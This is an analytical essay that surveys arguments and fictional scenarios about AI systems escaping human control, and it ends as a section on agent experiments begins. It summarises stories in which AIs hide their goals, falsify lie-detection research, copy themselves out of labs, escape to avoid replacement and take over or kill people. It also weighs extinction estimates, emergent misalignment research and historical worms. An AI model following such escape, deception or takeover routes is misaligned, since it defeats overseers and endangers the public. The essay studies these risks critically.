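Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that an AI could find people useful even if it didn't care about them. Sceptics often say that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes or looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, well below what a human cleaner charges. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything, whereas an AI can talk to us. Even a being with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the trouble of killing it.

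Grace grants that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can do, which would leave people little to bargain with except an offer to move aside. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take its trading partners apart and build better ones. Grace's argument therefore suits an AI that still needs people to do things for it, and any agent that escaped soon would be closer to that kind. Such an agent could hire people and treat them quite well without their knowing who was paying them or what the work was for.

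### Greenblatt's estimates

In notes he calls low-effort, Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, a subject he calls very speculative. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much, without their consent, that they are effectively different people.

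The largest part of his estimate concerns industry that spreads until people can't live alongside it. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least some small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. They might care a little themselves. Or they might expect others to reward them, such as aliens they later meet. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, they might be racing one another, or they might simply never get round to it, as human organisations seldom do well at tiny priorities. That gives

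0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid expansion at all. He ends with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. The other causes add to this:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
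|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people who die across all cases is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

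These figures depend on the 85%, which is a guess. The reader who proposed the AI that counts stars put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. With 12% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's first calculation gives 0.12 × 0.80, or about a one-in-ten chance that a small motive would save people, instead of seven in ten. No experiment helps much in choosing between these guesses, because nobody has observed an AI with that much power.

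Greenblatt's row for the takeover itself matters more for an AI that has escaped and controls little. He expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people if it does take over, because winning without killing them would be harder. Christiano likewise warns that weak systems might threaten people, or kill them because they had no gentler way to make themselves safe. An AI that has already won would give up little by sparing people, but one that could still lose might have to give up much more.

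Survival alone would not make the outcome harmless. Greenblatt stresses that people would lose power even if nobody died, and Soares concedes that humanity might end up in an alien zoo.

### Would a considerate character last?

Developers already try to give AI more than a slight concern for people. An escaped copy of a model would have the same weights as the deployed one, so if training gave the model a considerate character, the copy would presumably have it too.

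Some developers have planned for something close to this case. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that a model with strong evidence that its weights have been stolen should stop helping and become passive. It should not deceive people, sabotage anything or resist being shut down. A stolen copy that followed this guidance would be a clear example of a harmless uncontrolled AI.

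One commenter on Soares's post expects AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. The commenter thinks such an AI would leave people alone because they are already here. It would not be especially fond of humans, and would have treated intelligent octopuses the same way. The commenter adds that an AI with messy, humanlike scruples would not build a ruthless successor, since the successor's behaviour would offend it.

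However, training shows only how a model behaves in similar situations. The coin-collecting agent also did well until researchers moved the coin. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes game-playing systems that found ways to collect points without playing properly, sometimes by moving in circles indefinitely. A model rewarded for seeming considerate to human raters may have learned to be considerate or just to do what raters like.

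Experiments on models' character give mixed evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model apparently learns not just the answer but what kind of character would write it. This is encouraging for developers who train good conduct, because the effects of good examples might spread in the same way. But someone who stole a model could also undo some of that training with a few thousand bad examples.

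A model's character can shift without any new training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how closely several open models kept to the behaviour of the usual helpful assistant as conversations went on. The models stayed close to it when coding but drifted in long conversations about their own nature or with emotionally distressed users, and models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful replies. An escaped agent might spend weeks without a user, reading its own notes and messages from other programs, a situation few developers will have trained for.

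The argument from character is also stronger when a person released the copy than when it escaped on its own. If a thief or a careless engineer released it, there is no particular reason to think its character is worse than any other copy's. If it broke out against its instructions, its training has already failed in at least one respect, and people should trust the rest of its character less. Even for stolen models, the argument covers only those close to the model that developers tested. Soares's doubts are about an AI that has become far more capable and has reconsidered its values, and tests of a present model can't settle them.

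And a considerate copy could still do harm, like the agent that cancels orders for a medicine it believes unsafe.

### Moral insight

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligent AI would work out what is right without being trained to. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) describes this as an old disagreement between Kant and Hume. In the Kantian view, rational beings who learn more will change their desires and eventually want the same things, while in the Humean view, as in the orthogonality thesis, they can go on wanting anything. According to the essay, it is hard to believe that machines built to win wars, play chess, trade shares and comfort lonely people would all come to want the same things.

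A more careful version of this hope, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, combines two views in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If people can discover moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them too, and if internalism is right, it would then be motivated to act on them.

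In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. But the argument depends on both views. If they were independent, about 27% of specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41), and Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view, in which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

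Dung's main reply is that even if strong internalism is true, it doesn't help. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and feel no inclination to avoid it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong. Likewise, an AI could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the internalist would conclude only that it had not really made a moral judgement.

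Another argument treats moral ability as part of general intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters for knowledge may depend on each other, so that engineers couldn't easily remove one and keep the other. Dung replies that this would give the AI moral understanding without the wish to act on it. An AI could in principle have the understanding without the wish, but that doesn't refute Railton's suggestion, which is about how minds develop. A machine can learn simple games from almost any reward, but Dung leaves open whether it can become skilled at a wide range of real tasks only if its training rewards fall within certain limits. Such limits might rule out some goals, but not necessarily the bad ones.

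*Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examines another route to good behaviour. In an encyclopedia entry, *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox), Fox explains that people often treat one another well because they expect something in return or want a good reputation, and that some then come to value kindness for itself. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), an account of a talk by Fox, explains that kindness for the sake of return or reputation depends on others being able to monitor, reward and punish. An AI much more powerful than people would not need to care about any of these. If it guarded its existing goals, as Omohundro expects, it would also not let kindness become a goal in its own right.

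This reasoning gives some grounds for optimism about an AI that has only just escaped, because people can still punish it and it may still want to trade with them. But as with the treacherous turn, the good behaviour might last only as long as people stayed powerful. Fox and Shulman's case also depends on an AI guarding its goals against change, and Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this. If they are right, an AI could drift towards kindness or just as easily away from it.

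Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not do what people want. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a mind able to take every creature's point of view would have no special loyalty to humans. He finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form. To leave human life as it is, a moral AI would have to approve of slaughterhouses or at least tolerate them.

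### Help that nobody authorised

An uncontrolled AI that made people better off would fit the definition of a helpful outcome, but some people would still object to it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including several of this kind. In one, a "benevolent dictator" AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In another, a "protector god" AI knows nearly everything and makes people as happy as it can, but only in ways that let them feel in control of their lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

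People living under the protector god would be more helpless in one respect than subjects of the dictator, even though the protector god sounds gentler. The dictator's subjects know what rules them and can at least complain about a bad decision. If the hidden AI made a mistake, people would blame bad luck instead of the AI, which would have given them a false feeling of control.

The AI dictator's popularity is weaker evidence that its rule is good than it seems, because a very persuasive AI could produce that approval itself. Its rule still has a serious defence. Most people already live under laws that they did not choose and cannot change alone, and many would accept a ruler that ended war and disease. But they would lose the ability to remove it if it became worse, or if they changed their minds about what they wanted.

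These objections don't apply to every unrequested good deed. An agent that warns engineers about a faulty dam leaves the decision to them, and they can check the sensors and ignore the warning if it is wrong. But if the agent takes over the dam's gates because it operates them better, it gains lasting control, and the engineers then depend on it remaining both well-meaning and right.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control through such dependence even if no AI ever seized power. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want. For example, a government that raises most of its money from automated companies has less need to satisfy voters than one that relies on taxing their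 wages. Each replacement may make sense for whoever chooses it, and those who refuse are at a competitive disadvantage.

This process isn't inevitable, since voters could use the power they still have to secure a share of the wealth and a veto over important decisions. It mostly involves AI that people have authorised, but the same mechanism would work for unauthorised help. If an escaped agent ran a city's flood defences well for ten years, the city might stop training engineers for the job, and switching the agent off could then flood the city.

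## Written scenarios and the assumptions that decide how they end

The arguments for danger and for safety both leave out most of the events between an AI's escape and its effects. Anyone who writes those events as a story has to decide whose server the AI runs on, who pays for it, and what the engineers do when they come to work on Monday. A weak step is easier to spot in a story than in an argument because the author gets stuck on it.

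In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Clymer, an AI safety researcher, admits that he struggled to work out how his fictional AI could defeat the world's armies after secretly taking control of its developer's data centres. He was 22, hadn't studied biology seriously since high school, and disliked relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps" to fill in the answer. He finished the story, but warned that his guesses about this part were probably wildly off.

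Dates also make a story easier to check, as a minor slip in Clymer's shows. In his story, an AI starts a war between the United States and China in July 2026 and releases a plague two weeks later, but he dates the release to June. By his schedule for the laboratory work, the plague could not have started before about August.

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each further uncertain detail lowers that figure, even though details usually make a story more convincing. The ending could be more likely than the full story, because other chains of events might also lead to it.

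In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, Mukobi (2023) set his AI's escape in December 2024 and expected most of his guesses to be wrong. No such escape had happened by the end of that month, which is evidence against the speed of progress in his story but little evidence about how a later escape would go.

### Five accounts of AIs on the loose

Clymer's AI, U3, hides its goals from the company developing it while helping to improve itself. It takes over the company's computers, slips a copy of itself to foreign spies and reaches the internet from one of their servers. The company never finds out, partly because U3 falsifies the results of research meant to detect lying.

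Mukobi tells his story as a briefing for a government official. In the story, an AI copies itself out of Google DeepMind over a weekend by manipulating employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company announces the escape and asks for help, but nobody can find all the places the AI is running.

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* describes an escape that begins during a routine training run. The model reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001%, but the reward Clippy would get by taking over the world is so large that even this small chance begins to change its behaviour. The model had no wish for power until it read about Clippy.

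Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagines a population of escaped AIs. The scenario starts in mid-2026, after somebody publishes a model that can copy itself across cloud computers. Some people release copies carelessly, and others send them out on purpose with money and instructions. By November there are about 100,000 copies. Ånestrand supposes that 70% of them are trying to earn money, 20% are waging cyberwar for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Many still follow instructions, but he counts them as "rogue" because nobody can control them anymore.

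Hammond's (2023) series *AI and Leviathan* focuses more on governments than on any particular AI. *AI and Leviathan Part III*, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, describes a default future in which governments adapt too slowly. Some break up and others keep only a few core functions, while private organisations take over public services, including protection against the misuse of AI. Because Hammond follows institutions, the table compares only his ending with those of the other scenarios.

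| Account | Do people notice the escape? | How does the AI gain resources? | Can it improve itself? | How does it act physically? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | No | Remote jobs, trading and scams | Yes, mostly before it escapes | Through staff who don't know whom they work for, then recruits and robots | 3% of people are alive in January 2027, and the AI rules |
| Mukobi | Yes, within days | Scams and threats | Possibly; nobody can tell | Through people it threatens or persuades, and attacks on infrastructure | Open: the AI telephones the US president with demands |
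| Gwern | Only after several days | Stolen cryptocurrency and hijacked devices | Yes, it trains a much better successor within about a week | With hijacked drones, then nanomachines | The AI destroys humanity |
| Ånestrand | Yes, early | Money from the people who release it, then legal and illegal work | Very little at first; a later AI starts building its successor | Through people it pays or deceives, and attacks on infrastructure | A treaty gives the strongest AI territory in space |
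| Hammond | – | – | – | – | Governments break up or shrink, and private organisations take over |

### What turns a nuisance into a catastrophe

Money does little to explain the different endings, because the AIs in all four stories get it in similar ways. Whether people notice the escape also matters less than one might expect. In Gwern's story, a government AI detects the danger and urges its operators to shut things down. They only have the authority to check for a false alarm, so they rerun the analysis, and the escaped AI destroys the government's supercomputer while they are checking. In Clymer's story, rival AIs warn that U3 is untrustworthy, but officials ignore the warnings because the rivals' makers would profit from slowing down U3's developer. In Ånestrand's, a cloud company finds a powerful stolen model on its own machines. The company, or one of its employees, sells the model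 instead of reporting it, since the authorities would probably confiscate it without paying.

In each case somebody has the information in time and doesn't act on it. How much the delay costs depends on how quickly the AI is growing:

growth during a delay = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

Gwern's AI uses about 100,000 times as much computing power in its first week as its original training run did. If the growth were steady, it would double roughly every ten hours, and a one-day delay to double-check a warning would let the AI grow about fivefold. If the doubling time were four months instead, a delay of a whole week would add only about 4%. Whether the officials' hesitation is disastrous or hardly matters therefore depends on how fast the AI is assumed to grow.

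Ånestrand's timeline shows this best because it contains both cases. The early AIs can adjust their own training slightly and improve the software that lets them use tools, but they stay well behind the companies' best models. Even 100,000 of them cause something closer to a crime wave than a catastrophe. Then, in October 2027, the most capable AI yet built escapes and begins work on a better one. This is a far greater threat, and the scenario ends in a treaty only because the United States and China together build an AI with superior resources. The outcome depends mostly on how far the escaped AI is ahead of everything that people can use against it.

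That lead doesn't have to come from self-improvement. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* examines an argument Holden Karnofsky published in 2022, in which the AIs have only human-level ability but gain their advantage from numbers, with up to hundreds of millions running at once. They coordinate in secret and gather their resources at physical sites where people can't interfere. For this to happen, people must have built an enormous number of servers and put AIs to work on them, and there must be somewhere that armies and electricity companies can't reach. An agent hiding on a few stolen accounts has neither that many servers nor such a refuge.

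People would have a better chance of stopping an AI that acted before it was ready, and the scenarios differ on whether an AI would do so. Clymer's AI delays its treacherous turn until it no longer fears discovery. Gwern's AI has escaped but doesn't know whether its developers have noticed. If they have, waiting could be fatal because it has only one copy, so it decides to grow as fast as possible. Nobody has noticed, and Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it ever makes. Ånestrand's strongest AI escapes because its developer is about to replace it, which is the reason Bengio and colleagues gave for acting early.

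Clymer's and Gwern's plots need an AI that can break into computers and survive a determined search. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) still cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, but it also mentioned recent agents that resembled the kind people fear.

### From software to physical harm

However capable an AI is, it must affect the physical world to kill people. Gwern's AI does this with nanomachines. Clymer takes the difficulty more seriously. His AI thinks about a thousand times faster than a human expert, but its experiments still take days. It also needs people to do physical work, so it founds companies whose staff believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

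In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published a study of this step, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They studied three routes to extinction.

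The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive and might rebuild. This conclusion is only about extinction, so a war that killed billions would still count as survival.

**Pathogens.** The team was least certain about this route. It could neither establish that a pathogen was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to reach communities that had deliberately isolated themselves, while the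 people who ran its power stations were also dying.

**Geoengineering.** The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to the places that stayed habitable. Deliberately releasing far more powerful warming gases could. The team calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

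Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. But he says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, since each would take a long and deliberate effort.

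Extinction, as RAND defines it, is a very demanding test, and even Clymer's story does not meet it. The AI has the last three things on the list and is willing to kill almost everyone, but 3% of humanity, about 240 million people, survives.

The best published reply, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The criticism is fair, because Clymer couldn't work out what a superintelligence would do, and the RAND team was no better placed to rule anything out with certainty. One reader answered that the critics should name a fourth method. An example would strengthen their case, but the lack of one doesn't prove that no fourth method exists. The study also allows that an adversary might combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more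 vulnerable to the next.

The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. The comparison makes conquest look too easy for an AI, because the Dutch were already facing an invading army and the figure excludes deaths elsewhere in the fighting. An escaped AI also has no troops to occupy a country that surrenders. Still, taking control would require far fewer deaths than extinction, and an AI that already had control could kill everyone later, at its own pace and by whatever means it chose.

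The same objection weakens Vermeer's claim that extinction couldn't happen by accident. Vermeer argues that geoengineering extreme enough to cause extinction would have to be intentional because the AI would need to hide it from people. But the AI would need to hide it only while people could still stop it. An AI that had already taken power could run polluting industry openly and make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product, which is one of the outcomes MIRI warns about.

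The two sides also disagree about robots. The Observatory says that the study expects an AI to need generally capable robots to spread a pathogen, when it could hire or trick people instead. The Sociable's account of the study allows for human helpers too. Helpers might start an outbreak without knowing it, but they would be dead or in hiding by the time the AI needed somebody to repair its generators. Robots therefore matter most at the end of this route, which makes a partial catastrophe much easier to imagine than a complete one.

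Serious harm short of extinction doesn't require all four conditions. An agent can cut off a hospital's electricity without wanting to hurt anyone and without being able to outlive its maintainers. It needs access to equipment that people depend on, or to a person who will act on what it says. The Observatory points out that the RAND study treats deceiving people with authority over nuclear weapons as a serious risk. The AI would need to tell a lie that someone in authority believed, but it wouldn't need to control any weapons itself.

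Ånestrand describes more modest physical harm. His destructive AIs attack power grids, ports and water plants about as skilfully as professional human hackers would, and most of their attacks fail. They do more damage in areas such as disaster relief, where human attackers are rare and defences are therefore weaker. Poorer countries suffer most. This part of his timeline requires many persistent attackers and some badly protected systems, but not a superintelligence.

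### Why so few of the stories end well

None of the five accounts ends harmlessly. Ånestrand's comes closest to a good ending, but its treaty follows an engineered pandemic. His scenario does include helpful AIs. The 7% with miscellaneous goals include some instructed to help as many people as possible, and many of his AIs form relationships that benefit both sides. They also campaign for legal rights alongside a few million human supporters. But AIs with more dangerous goals or greater abilities decide how the story ends.

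The shortage of good endings partly reflects what the authors believe. Clymer calls his story "disturbingly plausible", but he also says that it is not a prediction and that he drew it from the most devastating futures he could imagine. Writers also have little to work with if an AI fails an identity check, can't rent a server and stops. Selecting scenarios in these ways can badly distort the record. Suppose that 99 out of 100 escapes came to nothing and one ended in catastrophe. If authors were 99 times as likely to write up the catastrophe as any one of the others, half of all published scenarios would be catastrophic.

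*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five futures that range from a new "AI winter" to an explosion in machine intelligence. They were chosen for variety as well as plausibility, so that governments could test a policy against all of them. Testing policies this way is a better use of scenarios than counting how many end badly, but a future in which AI progress stalls is different from one in which an AI escapes and does nothing. In a RAND exercise, officials faced uncontrolled agents with no known motives, but those agents were already doing damage.

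One small change would give Gwern's story a harmless ending. On its first night outside, the AI exists as a single copy, which runs very slowly on a stranger's server and fills the disk with data. If the owner had noticed the full disk and deleted the files, the story would have ended by morning. No author chose the outcome when real programs escaped their makers' control, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

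## Earlier programs that ran out of control

The Morris worm was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Programmers have released worms since the early 1970s to show that it could be done, to provide a service or to do damage. The worms had no aims of their own, but the results still show how far a program's effects can depart from what its programmer intended.

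### Two harmless aims

Creeper, which popular histories often call the first computer virus, was never out of control. Bob Thomas wrote it in 1971 at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. It moved around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed "I'm the Creeper. Catch me if you can." In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson, who wrote a version that copied itself, recalled that Creeper demonstrated a system for moving work to less busy computers. The operators had agreed to install that system, at most 28 machines ran the right software, and the team ran Creeper only a few times, without causing problems. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper to find and remove copies of Creeper, because he saw that a bug might leave such a program copying itself forever. He was remembering events from more than forty years earlier, but *The "Worm" Programs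 Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) also describes Creeper as a demonstration.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm without permission on 2 November 1988. He said he meant no damage, and a friend said Morris wanted to see if it could be done. The worm entered Unix computers through flaws in two common programs and by guessing weak passwords. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe how their team at MIT analysed the worm and found that it destroyed no data and left behind no code set to run later.

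The damage came from a mistake in how the program limited its copies. A new copy was supposed to check whether the machine already had one and, if so, one of the two would quit. Morris expected administrators to fake a copy's reply, so he made about one copy in seven carry on regardless. If 70 copies arrived at a machine, that rule alone would leave about ten extra copies running. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check also tended to fail on slow machines, so as copies piled up and slowed a computer down, more could accumulate even more easily.

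Most accounts say the worm infected 6,000 computers, but nobody made an official count. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the number to an estimate by somebody at MIT that the worm had infected 10% of the institute's machines. The press apparently applied that share to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

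According to GAO, most sites had removed the worm within two days, but Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it disrupted connections for many days. Some of the disruption came from the response. Many sites shut off mail because the worm was spreading through it, but the worm had other ways in, and engineers were using mail to send each other fixes. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The message reached MIT at about six on Saturday morning, according to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, when most sites no longer needed it.

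Estimates of the cost vary even more than estimates of the number of machines. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association put it at $96 million, which a Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated and self-serving", according to Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced*. Virus Bulletin reports that most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That looks too low, because two government laboratories alone put their combined losses at $172,500, which would leave only $27,500 for everybody else. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million is wide but easier to believe. Even McAfee's figure would make the worm only a "Deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale.

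### Programs that were meant to help

Shoch and Hupp built their worms at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers that mostly stood idle at night. Each worm consisted of several copies of a program, which ran on different machines and communicated with one another. If one copy stopped responding, the others found an idle computer and loaded a replacement. The worms displayed a cartoon of the day, placed wake-up calls by telephone and tested network connections on up to 120 machines. Shoch and Hupp left out the software needed to write to a computer's disk, so a faulty worm could not damage anybody's files.

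One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running and came back to find dozens of crashed computers. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it moved. The worm would load itself onto a new machine, crash it, and look for another. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, so nobody could reach them to switch them off. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built an emergency stop into every copy. They sent a special message over the network, and the worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building.

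The researchers could stop their worm because they had prepared for failure, though they had not foreseen this one. They then added a separate program that monitored worms for unusual growth and could shut one down automatically. Later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

Welchia was a worm written to help strangers. It appeared in August 2003, about a week after another worm, Blaster, began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia used the same flaw to enter computers, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's repair. It did delete Blaster, but Microsoft said it did not always install the repair successfully. It also sent so many messages in search of more computers that it clogged networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its unknown author had set it to delete itself at the start of 2004, months after it began clogging networks.

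Two later programs caused much less trouble. Linux.Wifatch, active since at least November 2014, logged in to home routers and similar devices whose owners had never changed a weak password. It removed other malicious software and tried to keep it out. Its creators, who called themselves the White Team, published the code in October 2015. Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, got into the same sort of device and closed the connections used by Mirai, a hostile program that used cameras and routers to knock websites offline. In April 2017, the security company Kaspersky counted about 300,000 devices infected with Hajime.

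Neither program gave a device lasting protection. Restarting a router generally cleared the program from its memory but left the weak password in place, so Mirai could get in again. A permanent repair would have meant changing more of somebody else's device, with a greater risk of breaking it.

### BrickerBot and the disputed meaning of a hostile aim

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, broke into poorly protected devices, overwrote their storage and cut their connections, leaving some permanently unusable. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, said he was protecting the internet by destroying devices before criminals could use them in attacks. He eventually claimed to have destroyed more than ten million, but nobody has confirmed that number.

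Even if its creator's motive was sincere and BrickerBot did prevent some attacks, a family whose router it destroyed still lost its internet connection and may never have learned why. People who were spared an attack would not have known it either, so no survey of users could have shown whether the program did more good than harm.

The harm Janit0r caused was fairly clearly hostile rather than a by-product, because his plan depended on breaking people's devices, even if he wanted to protect everybody else. He would presumably disagree, since he saw the owners' loss as a necessary part of a public service. The disagreement is about whether to judge the immediate aim or the one behind it, not about what the code did. The same problem would arise with an AI that shut down a power station to prevent what it believed would be a worse accident.

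### Good aims did not prevent harm

A program's aim is some guide to its effects, since one written to destroy devices will probably destroy some, but a harmless or helpful aim gave much less assurance. Creeper and the Morris worm were both demonstrations, yet Creeper bothered nobody and the Morris worm disrupted most of America's major research centres. The main differences were that Creeper ran on very few machines and that the people running them had agreed to take part. Welchia had a better purpose than the Morris worm but also clogged networks, because its author had paid too little attention to how it searched for new machines.

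These cases probably make runaway programs look more harmful than they are, because a program that spreads quietly and does nothing else is less likely to be recorded. Eichin and Rochlis point out that people noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded their computers. If its check for other copies had worked, it might have stayed on many machines unnoticed for weeks.

Defenders usually had no way to confirm what an author intended. During the first night of the Morris worm, they didn't know who had written it or whether it would start deleting files. Sudduth's message would have helped them stop it, but it was anonymous and carried a false address, so even people who received it in time had reason to distrust it. Defenders had to examine the program to learn what it would do. GAO reports that, according to computer experts, a few changes could have made the worm erase files or alter them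 unnoticed for weeks.

Hajime's author tried to reassure people with a message in which he described himself as a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions, and promised to sign important announcements. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the same person, but not that the person is honest. Hajime could also receive new components over its network, so even if the owner of an infected device correctly judged Hajime harmless, an update could make it harmful. The owner would also have had to trust Hajime's author to keep criminals from taking control of it.

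Security companies treated Welchia, Wifatch and Hajime as malicious software and told people how to remove them. Many owners of infected routers never knew the programs were there, so the programs often survived without anyone having decided to trust them. The companies' advice was still sensible, because owners who installed the security update or chose a better password got most of the benefit without leaving a stranger in control of the device. Deciding whether to remove a helpful AI could be harder if it was doing something that people could not easily do themselves.

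In 1991 an American appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the resulting losses. The court could apply this rule because there was a person to hold responsible, but the rule does not cover what to do about a program that is still running.

### Where the comparison fails

None of these programs could make plans, and none had goals, though some appeared to. Shoch and Hupp's simplest worm had no task except to keep running, and it replaced every machine it lost. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it did this only because Shoch and Hupp had programmed it to, so its persistence is not evidence that an intelligent agent would reason its way to the same behaviour.

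Worms were easier to stop because they couldn't plan. Administrators could block the Morris worm by creating an empty directory with a name the worm needed for one of its own files. Even a fairly weak AI agent might try a different name. The worm also missed opportunities that Eichin and Rochlis considered obvious. It didn't request lists of other computers from the servers that held them or look for privileged accounts on the machines it had entered. Because every copy followed the same instructions, a fix that worked on one machine would work on others of the same kind.

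Programmers could also read the worm's instructions. By the morning of 4 November, less than two days after its release, they had translated it back into a form they could study and knew enough to judge it harmless. Nobody can yet read an AI model's aims from its weights with similar confidence. Even someone who could might also need to know what the agent had been reading and what other people had told it to do.

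Worms were in one respect harder to contain than a large AI model would be. Hajime could run on a cheap camera, so it could spread to far more devices than an escaped model could, and it took less time to copy. But an AI agent could cause the same sort of trouble without copying itself, by writing a worm and releasing it.

An AI agent might also notice harm that a worm cannot. The Morris worm kept running while its copies brought computers to a halt. An agent that saw that it was slowing a hospital's network could stop, if it had any reason to care. Otherwise, it might slow down only enough to avoid attention.

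## What experiments show about AI agents given freedom

Researchers can't yet read an agent's aims from its weights, so they put agents in invented situations many times and count what the agents do. Since 2025 they have done this with agents that had no task, agents whose job gave them a reason to break rules, and agents that somebody was about to switch off. The companies and victims in these experiments are nearly all fictional, which protects the public but also means an agent may notice that the situation isn't real.

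### Agents with nothing to do

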